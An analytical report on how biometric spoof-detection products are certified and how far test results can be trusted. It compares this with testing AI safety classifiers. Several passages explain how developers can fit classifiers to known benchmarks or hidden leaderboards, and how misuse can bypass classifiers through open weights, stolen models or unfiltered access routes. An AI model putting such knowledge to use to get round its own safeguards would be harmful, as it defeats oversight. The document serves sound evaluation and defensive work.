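If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for that species is therefore about 2%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. FIDO uses the same rule for matching errors, but with 1.61 instead of 3 because it requires only 80% confidence.

A detector with a real weakness can easily get a clean result. If it misses 1% of the attacks of one species, the chance that it stops all 150 is 0.99^150, or about 22%. Smaller tests are easier still:

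| Attempts with one species, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a detector missing 1% gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 22% |

Retests improve a vendor's odds further. Biometric Update reported that iBeta lets a vendor retry once after failing in the testing phase, though the vendor has to pay for the hours already used. If a vendor resubmitted the detector unchanged, its chance of a clean result for that species in at least one of the two tests would be about 39%.

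If none of the 900 attempts succeeds, pooling the six species gives an upper bound of 0.33%, compared with 2% for each species alone. The pooled figure bounds only the average over the six species in equal numbers, and a thief will use whichever works best. Pooling is still useful for detecting a general weakness, because a detector that missed 1% of attacks from every species would stop all 900 only about once in 8,500 tests. A clean Level 1 result is thus strong evidence against a slight weakness to all six species, but much weaker evidence against a weakness to just one.

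Testing more species is expensive because the number of attempts grows in proportion. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimated that one could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations.

### Why 150 attempts count for less than they seem to

The 150 attempts aren't independent, although the calculations so far assume they are. The laboratory has only 15 fakes of each species and presents each one ten times. If a mask fails the first time because its colour is slightly off, it will probably fail the other nine times for the same reason.

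In an extreme case, one in every 15 masks of some species would fool the product every time and the rest never would, giving a true success rate of 6.7%. If a laboratory made 150 attempts, each with a different mask, the chance that all of them would fail is about 0.003%. If it made the same number of attempts with only 15 masks, that chance rises to 36%, because it might not make a single mask that works.

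If the ten attempts with each fake always had the same outcome, the test would effectively contain 15 observations, and the upper bound after a clean result would be 18% instead of 2%. The actual bound is somewhere in between, depending on how much the outcome varies between presentations of the same fake. With the six volunteers of iBeta's whole-system tests, the upper bound under the same assumption would be 39%. ISO/IEC likewise bases the uncertainty for a species on the number of fakes and the number of people. The same problem would arise with prompts if a tester reworded 15 harmful requests ten times each.

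For false rejections, FIDO already takes the cautious approach of counting people rather than attempts. In its smaller tests, 25 people make ten genuine attempts each, and its rule-of-three calculation treats these as 25 observations. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% limit. The same method applied to a spoof test with 15 people gives 1.61/15, or 10.7%, so even blocking every spoof doesn't show that a product meets the 7% limit for a species. Blocking every spoof would have been enough with the 25 volunteers that FIDO required before 2021.

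The remedy is to make more fakes rather than present the same ones more often. Masks are expensive to make, but printed photos are cheap, so a laboratory could at least do this for Level A.

### Counting the real users who are turned away

A detector that rejected everyone would stop every attack and score an APCER of 0%, so testers also have to measure how often it rejects real users in the same test. iBeta alternates one real presentation with three attacks, so a run of 150 attacks includes 50 real presentations.

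At first iBeta set no limit on these rejections. It later capped them at 20%, then lowered the cap to 15%, with 10% for Level 3. It reviews the cap every six months. If the product can't recognise a real volunteer, iBeta suspends the test, because a high rejection rate biases the result.

A cap of 15% is still very lenient. At that limit, a bank's selfie check would turn away 150 of every 1,000 honest customers. iBeta's letters give the attack result but leave the BPCER to the final report, so the public knows only that it was within the cap. Letters for a very good detector and for one with a very strict threshold can therefore look the same.

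FIDO publishes more here, and its list gives a false reject rate of 0.14% for iProov's product and 4.40% for Candour's. These rates cover the whole system, so they include honest users whose face didn't match their document as well as those the detector took for fakes. A transaction also counts as a rejection if every attempt to capture a real user's face fails.

Even these figures probably understate how often the products reject people in ordinary use. The FIDO Alliance requires volunteers who are familiar with the product and motivated to succeed, and lets them practise first. The laboratory varies conditions such as lighting and pose, but does not have to test every environment in which rejections would be more common. Bank customers who do a selfie check once, on an old phone in a dark room, are likely to be rejected more often.

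## What the vendor learns before, during and after the test

In a FIDO test, the vendor doesn't choose the attacks but knows which ones to expect. The FIDO Alliance requires the laboratory to give the vendor the "recipes, procedures, and materials" for the chosen species "well in advance of testing". The vendor doesn't get the fakes themselves, and it learns how well each species worked only after the test.

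| What there is to know | Who has it | When the vendor gets it in a FIDO test |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | Anyone | Before applying |
| Recipes, procedures and materials for the chosen species | Laboratory and vendor (FIDO gets the recipes) | "Well in advance of testing" |
| The fakes themselves | Laboratory | Only as a description in the report |
| Images from the test | Laboratory | Never for software-only products, otherwise by agreement with the laboratory |
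| Log of every attempt | Laboratory, and FIDO on request | Never |
| Success rate of each species | Laboratory, vendor and FIDO | After the test, before FIDO |

### Public lists and private recipes

A vendor can guess much of a test before it contacts a laboratory. FIDO publishes examples of attack species for fingerprints, faces, eyes and voices, sorted by level. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard, which costs 181 Swiss francs, classifies known attack types. In its 2022 comparison, iBeta listed typical attacks for its first two levels, such as photographs and paper masks at Level 1 and silicone or latex masks at Level 2.

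The recipes are much more specific. Since each model of printer makes a separate species, the recipe for a printed photo presumably has to name the printer. A vendor could buy that model and make practice fakes of its own staff. FIDO's requirements don't restrict what the vendor does with the recipes. They don't define "well in advance" either, so one vendor might have a week to prepare and another three months.

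How much knowing the recipes helps the vendor depends on when the product is frozen. The vendor has to hand over a working version before the laboratory can choose the four tailored species. The FIDO Alliance's certification policy also requires the vendor to deliver the product at a qualification stage, before the main test. If the laboratory then tested exactly that version, knowing the recipes would not help the vendor in that test. But FIDO doesn't expressly require the laboratory to do so. It requires the threshold to stay fixed "during testing", which leaves a gap between the arrival of the recipes and the first attack. A vendor could presumably deliver an improved version in that time. FIDO could close the gap by requiring vendors to submit the final version before the laboratory sends any recipes.

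For less common biometrics, such as the pattern of veins in a palm, the vendor has even more influence. FIDO has no list of attacks for these, so the vendor must propose the attack species, which FIDO then approves. This gives the vendor a reason to propose attacks that its product already stops.

The vendor also has to tell the laboratory how the product is configured and how it detects spoofs, and the laboratory must report what it knew about both. A FIDO tester may therefore know more about the detector than most thieves would, which offsets some of the vendor's advantage.

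### Images, logs and results

Many face verification products run on the vendor's servers, so in normal use the vendor receives every image. Testing such a product in the ordinary way would send the vendor pictures of all the laboratory's fakes. FIDO forbids this for software-only products, which capture the face with ordinary devices such as phones. The vendor must package the software so that the laboratory can run it on its own computers or at a cloud provider of its choice. The laboratory has complete control of this copy and exclusive access to it during the test. The vendor may not store test images for later use, and nobody may share them with the vendor.

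FIDO's general policy is looser and lets the laboratory give the vendor test subjects' biometric data by agreement. The stricter rule presumably takes precedence for software-only products, but a company that makes fingerprint sensors could still ask for the data. FIDO requires stored biometric data to be encrypted, but in its own example both the vendor and the laboratory can decrypt it.

The laboratory must not give the vendor its log, which records the time, tester, type and outcome of every attempt. But FIDO prefers the product to write the log automatically, so a careful laboratory would check that no copy remains on a device before returning it.

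The report to the vendor describes how the laboratory made the fakes and gives the success rate of each type, but leaves out the volunteers' identities. The vendor therefore learns where its product is weakest even if it passes.

These distinctions are harder to maintain for an AI safety classifier. A vendor can know the recipe for a mask without having a picture of the laboratory's mask, but a prompt is both the attack and the record of it. A developer that runs the classifier on its own servers receives each test prompt as soon as the laboratory uses it. FIDO's rule on exclusive access would therefore matter more for classifiers than for spoof detectors. The rule would be easy to apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. It would be much harder to apply to Constitutional Classifiers++, whose first stage reads activity inside Claude, so the laboratory would need a copy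 of Claude as well.

### How iBeta prepares its clients

iBeta's 2022 comparison contains no promise to send vendors the recipes. The fullest account of how it prepares clients, including the readiness review in which it chooses the species, is a Biometric Update article from the launch of Level 3. The article is a sponsored post, so it is best read as iBeta's description of itself.

According to the article, iBeta gives the vendor a checklist and discusses the product with them. A vendor that fails the readiness review may retake it twice, in addition to the one paid retry in the testing phase. iBeta did not mention retries in its 2022 comparison, and neither account explains what a vendor must do to pass the review or what iBeta tells a vendor that fails. If the review includes trial attacks, a vendor could learn a good deal from three rounds of it.

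FIDO's qualification stage has a similar purpose. The laboratory should normally run a pre-test with at least one attack, mainly to check that the product works with the laboratory's equipment. The vendor, the laboratory and FIDO must then agree that they see no obvious obstacle to certification, so a product with an obvious problem may never reach the official test.

iBeta's staff also encourage vendors to prepare. Ryan Borgstrom, its director of biometrics, said in the sponsored article that companies should do their own testing and keep training their models, which synthetic data had made somewhat easier. His deputy, David Yambay, suggested that they take their time before the test. This is good advice, and a vendor that follows it will probably have a better product. But a laboratory that gives it can't assume its attacks will be new to the detector.

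A vendor that fails may learn less than one that passes. Biometric Update, describing an iBeta white paper, reported that a standard spoof test ends once the product reaches the error rate for a pass or a fail. At iBeta's Level 1, which tolerates no successful attacks, the first success would end the test. The vendor would know that one species of spoof had fooled its product but nothing about the species iBeta hadn't yet tried.

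A vendor that wants to know more can pay iBeta for an "ad hoc" test, whose terms the two work out together. The vendor could presumably use it to rehearse with the laboratory that will later run its official test.

### What a retry is worth

A retry helps even a vendor that changes nothing. If the chance of passing one test is *q* and the two tests are independent, the chance of passing at least one is:

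1 − (1 − *q*)²

For a detector that misses 1% of the attacks of one species, this raises the 22% chance of a clean result to 39%. How much a retry helps depends heavily on how weak the detector is, as the table shows for 150 attempts with that species and no weakness to the others:

| Attacks of one species that the detector misses | Chance of passing on the first try | Chance of passing with one retry |
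|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 72% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

One retry therefore does little for a vendor with a seriously flawed product and mostly helps those with small weaknesses. This seems fair for a detector that misses only one attack in a thousand, since a first failure would be bad luck. More retries increase the risk that a flawed detector passes. A detector that misses 1% of attacks would pass at least one of three tests about 53% of the time, and at least one of five about 71% of the time. iBeta's limit applies only to its own tests, so a vendor that had used up its retries could presumably go to another laboratory.

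A laboratory could offset the effect of a second try by making each test longer. With 213 attempts per species instead of 150, a detector that misses 1% of spoofs would have about a 22% chance of passing over two tries, the same as it now has in one try.

These figures again treat all attempts as independent, including those in different tests. If the laboratory reused the same masks and each mask behaved as before, an unchanged product would fail again. With new masks, it could pass. But few vendors would resubmit an unchanged product after paying for a failed test, and one that had retrained its detector first could have a much better chance of passing.

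### Failures leave no public record

A buyer can't tell from a typical confirmation letter how many tries a product needed. In its December 2025 letter on Iris ID's face recognition device, iBeta gives the testing dates, November 24 to December 30, but doesn't mention the readiness review, name the five species it used, or state whether this was the first attempt. The software has changed since iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025), which is normal for a product under development and isn't evidence of a failure, but a letter issued after a failed first attempt could look identical.

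iBeta's public list of letters doesn't help either. It covers products that passed, and iBeta notes that even some of these are missing because the client chose not to post its letter. A product's absence from the list could mean that it failed, that its vendor prefers privacy or that iBeta never tested it. FIDO doesn't publish pending applications, so an outsider can't spot a failure there by watching for an application that never leads to a certificate.

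Laboratories could publish more without revealing how to make the spoofs. BixeLab's letter for the software company Neurotechnology, as reported by Biometric Update, gives 2 errors in 390 attacks and 1 error in 65 real presentations, which is more informative than a bare pass. The overall success rate for attacks was 0.5%, but if BixeLab divided its attacks equally among the six species and both errors came from one species, the rate for that species was 3.1%. Publishing the results for each species would show whether this happened, and laboratories could also publish the number of previous attempts at the test.

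### Training data made for the test

Because the attacks are predictable, vendors can buy examples of them. OpsMatters' *iBeta Certification*, which is essentially marketing for the data company Axon Labs, advertises a dataset of more than 28,800 videos showing seven types of attack, made specifically for iBeta's Level 1. Axon also sells recordings of silicone masks for Level 2 and offers a "Pre-iBeta Level 2 attack pack".

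The article claims that a Brazilian financial company passed Level 1 on its first attempt with Axon's help, and that a digital bank in Vietnam passed Level 2 after a project lasting about a month. This is evidence that a market exists, but the article doesn't name either client or show how their products would have done without Axon's data, so it can't show that the data improve results.

The article advises vendors to train on phones like the ones the laboratory uses, which it says are about three years old on average. For the Vietnamese bank, Axon added videos of real European users "to match lab conditions". The stated aim was to resemble iBeta's test, and the bank's customers presumably look different, though more varied faces may well have improved the product.

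### Should vendors know the recipes?

FIDO doesn't say why it sends vendors the recipes, but there are several good reasons to do so. It is fairer to vendors, who can dispute a FIDO decision much more effectively if they know what the laboratory did. A vendor may also notice before the test that a recipe is unsuitable for its sensor. And another laboratory can't repeat a test without knowing how to make the fakes.

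Disclosure also helps vendors fix known weaknesses. When a printed photo gets past a bank's selfie check, the bank's customers are better off if the vendor finds out. Keeping the recipe for a Level A attack from the vendor would protect nobody, since by definition a layman can carry out such an attack within a day.

The main argument against disclosure is that vendors will prepare for the test and neglect other attacks. In her 2021 interview with Biometric Update, iBeta's Gail Audette said that if certifiers require products to stop very specific attacks, vendors will design for those attacks and criminals will learn to use others. By her count, FIDO's rules at the time prescribed ten of the twelve fakes. She contrasted this with iBeta's more flexible readiness review. iBeta sold that review, though it also sold FIDO tests.

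Audette's objection is strongest when buyers treat a test result as a forecast. A pass on known recipes shows that the product stops those attacks, which matters because they are common and cheap. It is much weaker evidence about an attack the vendor has never seen. Advance notice can also favour richer vendors, who can afford to make hundreds of practice masks while a start-up tests a few.

A scheme could keep most of the benefits of disclosure and still include some surprise. Common Criteria evaluators develop some of their attacks during the evaluation, so the vendor can't have those recipes in advance. FIDO could do something similar with its four tailored species. The laboratory could send the other ten recipes early, as it does now, and hold back these four until the vendor had submitted its final version. The vendor would still get all the recipes eventually and could fix any weaknesses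 the test had found.

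## How tested products perform against other attacks

A pass on a known attack suite is most useful to a buyer if it also predicts how the product will handle attacks outside the suite. The best test would be to run a second set of attacks, new to the vendor, on the same version of the product that was certified and compare the error rates. The available evidence is less direct. US government bodies have tested face products with attacks they chose themselves, and researchers have trained detectors on some types of fake and tested them on others.

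### NIST's test with undisclosed attacks

In 2023 NIST tested 82 prototype face PAD algorithms from 45 developers, as Ngan, Grother and Hom report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023). Entry was free, and each developer could submit two algorithms. All were passive, which means they judge a photo or video without requiring the user to blink or turn their head. NIST could therefore run every algorithm on the same stored images, about 20,000 of attacks and 21,000 of real people. It kept the images on its own computers, which makes this about as close as PAD testing comes to testing an AI classifier on a withheld set of prompts.

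NIST didn't tell the developers which nine types of attack it would use. All nine were publicly documented, so a developer could have prepared for them, but only by preparing for many others too. Ngan and colleagues wanted developers to build detectors that work against unknown attacks rather than tune them to specific ones, and noted that real attackers don't advertise their methods either. After the test, NIST named only the types that several developers already detected well.

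The table shows results for impersonation, where the attacker pretends to be someone else. Each algorithm uses the threshold at which it wrongly flags 1% of real images. The best algorithm differs from row to row.

| Attack type | Attacks missed by the best algorithm | Attacks missed by the tenth-best |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% |
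| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |

Ten algorithms stopped more than 99% of attacks that used printed photos and screens, which every vendor expects. Type 4 attacks were much harder to stop. To miss only 1% of them, even the best algorithm would have had to flag 20% of real images.

Success against one type of attack poorly predicted success against another. An algorithm from the vendor ID R&D missed none of the photo and screen attacks and 2% of the silicone masks. At the same threshold, it missed 10% of type 1 attacks and 42% each of type 4 and type 7 attacks. A laboratory that tested it only with photos and silicone masks would have found that it missed very few attacks.

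Every algorithm had a higher error rate on a slight variation of a known attack, in which the image showed only the face, without the attacker's hands or the edges of the paper or tablet. One algorithm, from Alice Biometrics, had missed none of the photo and screen attacks, but on this variation it fell out of the top ten, which means it missed about 6% or more. Some detectors had apparently relied on the hands or the edges rather than on the fake face itself.

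Some developers may have trained on type 4 and still failed because it is a hard attack, so these figures don't prove that surprise caused the errors. The secrecy also prevents buyers, such as banks, from telling whether they are likely to face type 4.

NIST also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. Different detectors evidently miss different fakes, so a buyer worried about unfamiliar attacks might do better with two products than with one.

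### Homeland Security's tests of commercial products

NIST's results are more than three years old and cover only prototypes. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested commercial products in two rounds at the Maryland Test Facility. Before the first round, Biometric Update's *DHS remote identity validation demonstration details revealed ahead of first deadline* reported that DHS would sign research agreements with the vendors and publish their results under aliases. Each vendor can choose whether to reveal its alias. DHS's results therefore include the failures, unlike iBeta's public list of letters.

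For the first round, in 2024, DHS chose 21 of 25 applicants and considered them broadly representative of the state of the art, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Six were active products, which require the user to do something, and 15 were passive. DHS wanted products to miss fewer than 3% of attacks. It tested each active product on two phones. Of the 12 combinations, 10 met this goal for the simplest class of attack, but only 6 did for the two harder classes.

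Results varied widely between products in the DHS evaluation. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive products missed none of more than 1,200 attacks. Another product missed 88% of the attacks with screens and printouts, compared with a median miss rate of 2%. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* identifies ID R&D as the maker of one of the four products with perfect scores. ID R&D may have fixed the weaknesses that NIST found a year earlier, or DHS may not have used those types of attack.

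The newest results are from the second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which DHS held in 2025 and reported on in March 2026. The vendor Paravision (2026) describes a test with 645 volunteers, three models of phone and three classes of attack. Class A consists of printouts and screens, class B of masks and cut-out photos, and class C of fakes that need special hardware or more money. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active products met DHS's minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of the 12 passive products did. It also describes spoof detection as far worse than face matching.

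DHS scored the products strictly. Incode, another vendor in the test, explains that the published error rate is for the subtype of attack that worked best against the product, not an average.

Several vendors have published results from RIVR and from another test:

| Vendor | Attacks missed in another test | Attacks of the worst subtype missed in RIVR |
|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | 0% at iBeta Levels 1 and 2 | 0% |
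| Paravision | 0% at iBeta Level 2 | 1.7% |
| Idemia | 0% in DHS's 2024 round | 3.3% |
| Incode | 0% at iBeta Level 3 | About 14% |

The figure for Incode is inferred from two claims. Paravision says the next-best passive product had eight times Paravision's error rate, and Incode says it came second.

Identy.io is the best example of a product that passed laboratory testing and also performed well against other attacks. In its press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company says it was the only one of the 18 entrants to stop every attack. It also rejected 6% of real users, above DHS's limit of 5%.

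Chance could explain the small difference between Paravision's two results, since one successful attack in 60 would give an error rate of 1.7%. Incode's gap is much larger, but Incode had worked on its models in the two to three months between RIVR and its iBeta test. Its better score could reflect a better product, easier attacks or both. The other vendors may also have changed their products between tests.

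Three of these vendors have a perfect score from iBeta, but their RIVR results are 0%, 1.7% and about 14%. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* likens iBeta's test to a safety mark on an electrical product and RIVR to a consumer magazine's comparison. Paravision did well in RIVR and has an obvious interest in this view, but the comparison seems right. An iBeta pass shows that a product meets a minimum standard, but it gives buyers little help in choosing between products that pass.

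A product that stops the hardest attacks may still miss easier ones. Aware's passive product blocked every class C attack but fell short of DHS's overall mark for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, so it must have missed too many of the cheaper class A or B attacks. A laboratory that tests at a high level should also test at the lower levels.

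Neither Biometric Update nor the vendors mention what DHS told the entrants about its attacks. RIVR is therefore evidence of how the products perform against a different set of attacks, but the vendors may have seen those attacks before.

### When only the lighting changes

A detector can also do worse in new conditions when nobody is attacking it. The DHS-funded study *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) examined how often nine passive products, each from a different vendor, rejected real people. All nine vendors claimed their products could detect highly sophisticated attacks, and eight of the products were already in commercial use in 2024.

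In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All used an app that took the picture automatically, with no help from staff. About half also took pictures with staff guidance, in office lighting and in near darkness. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of real users. Howard and colleagues counted a failure to respond as a rejection and considered a product acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% of real users on its worst phone.

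| Conditions | Average rejection rate | Median | Products below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level light, automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. One product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. Another rejected 44% of Samsung users even in office light. Only one product kept its rejection rate below 3% in all three conditions.

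To separate the effect of the conditions from that of the product and the phone, Howard and colleagues fitted a logistic model. If *p* is the chance that a product rejects a real user, then:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + product effect + phone effect + effect of the conditions

Low light had an estimated effect of 1.40, which multiplies the odds of a rejection by e^1.40, or about four. Automatic capture roughly doubled the odds. A typical product with a rejection rate of 1.4% in office light would reach 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The customer's phone, which banks can't choose, mattered almost as much as the vendor.

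This experiment included no attacks, so it isn't evidence about unfamiliar fakes. But false rejections can weaken security indirectly. Howard and colleagues point out that if real customers keep failing the check, a company may loosen the threshold, and the product then stops fewer attacks even in good light. The error rates from a certification test would then no longer describe the product in use.

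### Species left out of training

NIST and DHS don't know what each vendor used for training, so they can't fully tell whether a product missed an attack because it was unseen in training or because it was hard to detect. Researchers who train their own detectors can make this distinction by leaving some attack species out of the training data. Howard and colleagues note that public collections of spoof images are less useful for testing commercial products because vendors can train on them.

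LivDet, a series of fingerprint spoof-detection contests, gradually added unseen attacks to its tests. Its original rules included none, according to *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods* (Kolberg, Gomez-Barrero and Busch, 2020). The 2015 contest added three unseen kinds of fake, and all the fakes in the 2017 and 2019 tests were of unseen kinds.

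Kolberg and colleagues review several studies that found higher error rates on unseen fakes, but they don't compare the sizes of the increases because the studies used different data and methods. More encouragingly, one group of researchers found that training on six of twelve species (types of fake) was enough to detect the other six, because the two sets were similar.

Kolberg and colleagues tested detectors on 45 species of fake fingerprint. They used a prototype scanner with infrared cameras and a laser to collect 19,711 recordings of real fingers and 4,339 of fakes. They trained ten detectors and also combined the scores of two of them. They first included every species in training, then left one group of similar species out of training at a time and tested the detectors on that group.

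The combined detector missed 1.8% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.2% when it had trained on every species of fake. The table compares seen and unseen fakes by group. The figures for seen fakes are estimates that assume each group made up the same share of the first test as of the whole collection.

| Group of fakes | Missed when seen in training | Missed when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Full fake fingers | About 3% | 5.6% |
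| Transparent overlays | About 7% | 10.7% |
| Semi-transparent overlays | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opaque overlays | About 0.1% | 0% |

Leaving opaque or semi-transparent overlays out of training made little difference, probably because the remaining fakes were similar enough to them. Transparent overlays were the hardest group to detect whether or not they were included in training, so leaving them out doesn't account for all of their high error rate.

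Leaving a group out of training may reduce performance more than the table shows. The detectors trained on only 807 real samples and 807 fakes in the first test, but on 9,956 real samples and at least 1,027 fakes in the others. The extra data probably made up for some of the performance lost by leaving out a group.

Kolberg and colleagues also tested detectors on fakes made from materials left out of training. The combined detector missed between 0.1% and 3.4% of the fakes in three groups of materials, but 20% in the fourth. All 66 of those misses in the fourth group came from a single material, which had only 116 samples in the collection. One colour of this material reflects infrared light almost exactly as skin does. The combined detector had the lowest error rate when training included every type of fake, but it ranked seventh on the fourth group, where the best single detector missed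 about 7%.

A product that does well against known species will therefore do well against similar fakes, but it may not do well against a fake that looks real to its particular sensor. This is a good reason for FIDO to tailor some species to the product, as it does. It also suggests that a laboratory learns more from testing one species unlike the others than from testing several similar ones.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

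Since these older studies, vendors and laboratories have become much more concerned about injection attacks, such as feeding a product digital video that its camera never recorded. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, and NIST left injection attacks out of its 2023 evaluation. A product could therefore stop every mask and photo in a test and still accept injected video.

Europe's standards body, CEN, responded with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099:2025. iBeta began selling tests against it in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. iBeta's David Yambay called the specification a stopgap until an ISO/IEC standard, planned for 2027, is ready. He said many vendors were seeking the test because Europe was moving towards a deadline for having it done.

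The specification assigns points to an attack based on factors such as the time and expertise it requires, and the total determines the attack's level. Yambay recalled the upper limits as 39 points for Level 2 and 49 for Level 3. Level 2 includes software that imitates a camera, and Level 3 includes tampering with the phone's operating system. A Level 3 test also covers the easier attacks. As tools improve, an attack can lose points and move to a lower level, much as FIDO expects to regrade its physical attacks.

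iBeta tests the whole system rather than the injection detector alone. It works with a cybersecurity partner that tries to get fake video through, and it doesn't mind which part of the product stops the attack. This is sensible, because a thief doesn't care either. But a buyer who later replaces another part of the system could lose the protection without changing the detector.

AI safety classifiers have a similar gap, because they can't block misuse that never passes through them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, as could someone who stole a company's private model. A company can also leave a gap by accident, as Anthropic did when its bioweapons filters were off for contractors.

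A laboratory could check for accidental gaps by listing every route to the model, such as the public app, the developer interface and contractors' accounts. It could then test each route with a few prompts that the classifier is known to block. This would add little to the cost of a classifier test, but it would not cover copies of the model outside the company's control.

### Fraud in real use

NIST, DHS, and Kolberg and colleagues report error rates from tests, and the vendors mostly quote test results too. None of these results measures fraud in real use, so they can't show whether banks that use certified products suffer less fraud than banks that don't.

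Such a comparison would be difficult. A bank that accepts a very good fake may not find out until the victim complains, if at all. Banks with the worst fraud may also be the first to buy certified products, which could make certification look useless or even harmful. And if a product stops masks well, thieves may switch to injection or to tricking customers into passing the check themselves, so total losses might not fall.

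A better study would follow the same banks before and after they switched to a certified product and record how each fraud got through. It would need to count blocked attacks as well as successful ones, because a fall in losses could mean that fewer thieves tried.

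## What a score means after retraining on the test attacks

A laboratory can use the same set of attacks either to check that a product stops those particular attacks or to estimate how often it will stop attacks that nobody has tried on it yet. Both uses produce a miss rate, so the two are easy to confuse. If the developer trains the product on the test attacks, it gets better at stopping them, but its miss rate on them is no longer a good estimate of how often it will miss other attacks.

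If a harmful prompt that gets past a classifier is circulating online, the developer should retrain the classifier on it, and a customer can reasonably ask for proof that the classifier now blocks it. Software companies do much the same when they keep a test for every bug they have fixed and run all of these tests before each release. The customer should expect a perfect score on such a check.

A buyer who reads "0% missed" in a brochure usually wants an estimate of how often the classifier will miss attacks in use. Because attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the prompts in a benchmark, that estimate requires testing with attacks that the developer could not prepare for.

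### An invented example

Suppose a safety classifier misses 20% of the harmful prompts that real attackers send. It also misses 20% of the 1,000 harmful prompts in a public benchmark, or about 200. About 5% of real attacks closely resemble a benchmark prompt. The developer adds all 1,000 prompts to the training data, and the next version catches them and everything that resembles them, but is no better at catching other attacks.

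The new version misses 0% of the benchmark. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Its miss rate on real attacks is:

0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 20% = 19%

Retraining has raised the benchmark score by 20 points but improved protection by only one. The upper bound on the miss rate is too low by a factor of about 60. Its arithmetic is correct, but the rule of three assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the attacks the classifier will face and were not used to build it. A longer benchmark would not fix this. If the developer trained on 10,000 public prompts in the same way, the upper bound would fall to 0.03%, but the real miss rate would still depend on how many real attacks resemble those prompts.

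The assumption that the classifier learns nothing else is too pessimistic, because training on some harmful prompts usually helps with others. Let *g* be the share of its other misses that the retraining also fixes. The real miss rate is then 0.95 × 20% × (1 − *g*):

| Other misses that retraining fixes (*g*) | Benchmark prompts missed | Real attacks missed | Expected misses among 1,000 new attacks |
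|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 19% | 190 |
| 25% | 0% | 14% | 143 |
| 50% | 0% | 9.5% | 95 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.9% | 19 |

The benchmark score is the same in every row. The 0% is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned what harmful requests have in common, though a developer who claims this may be right. Testing on 1,000 new attacks would easily distinguish the rows. Retraining could also make the classifier worse, for example by teaching it to flag harmless prompts that share the benchmark's style. A test with only harmful prompts would not detect this problem.

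### What repeated tests give away

A developer can also fit a product to a test without seeing the test items, by submitting many versions and keeping whatever scores well. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 attributes each and labeled every point at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They used half of the points for training and half as a holdout set, meaning data withheld for testing. A simulated analyst then kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set.

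Machine learning competitions have the same problem, because they typically score every entry on one hidden set and publish a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple exploit in which a contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The result climbs the leaderboard although it is no better than guessing. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the best published score can grow with the square root of the number of entries. The paper's alternative, also called the Ladder, publishes a new score only when an entry beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. The worst-case error then grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of entries.

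The Ladder works because it reveals so little about the hidden items. The same reasoning gives a limit on the error when a laboratory tells developers only whether they passed. If the developer finished the classifier before any test, the chance that its miss rate on *n* independent items differs from its true miss rate by more than *e* is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

Now suppose that the developer has already had *k* pass-or-fail answers from the same set. There are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of answers, so the developer could arrive at no more than 2^*k* different classifiers because of them. The chance that the estimate is badly off for at least one of these is at most 2^*k* times as large as for a single classifier. Setting this chance equal to *d*, the accepted chance that the bound fails, and solving for *e* gives:

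*e* = √[(*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*)]

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state this result in a more general form and trace it to the work of Dwork's group. With 1,000 withheld items and *d* = 0.05, the bound grows as follows:

| Earlier pass-or-fail answers | Maximum error in the estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 4.7 points |
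| 3 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 19 points |

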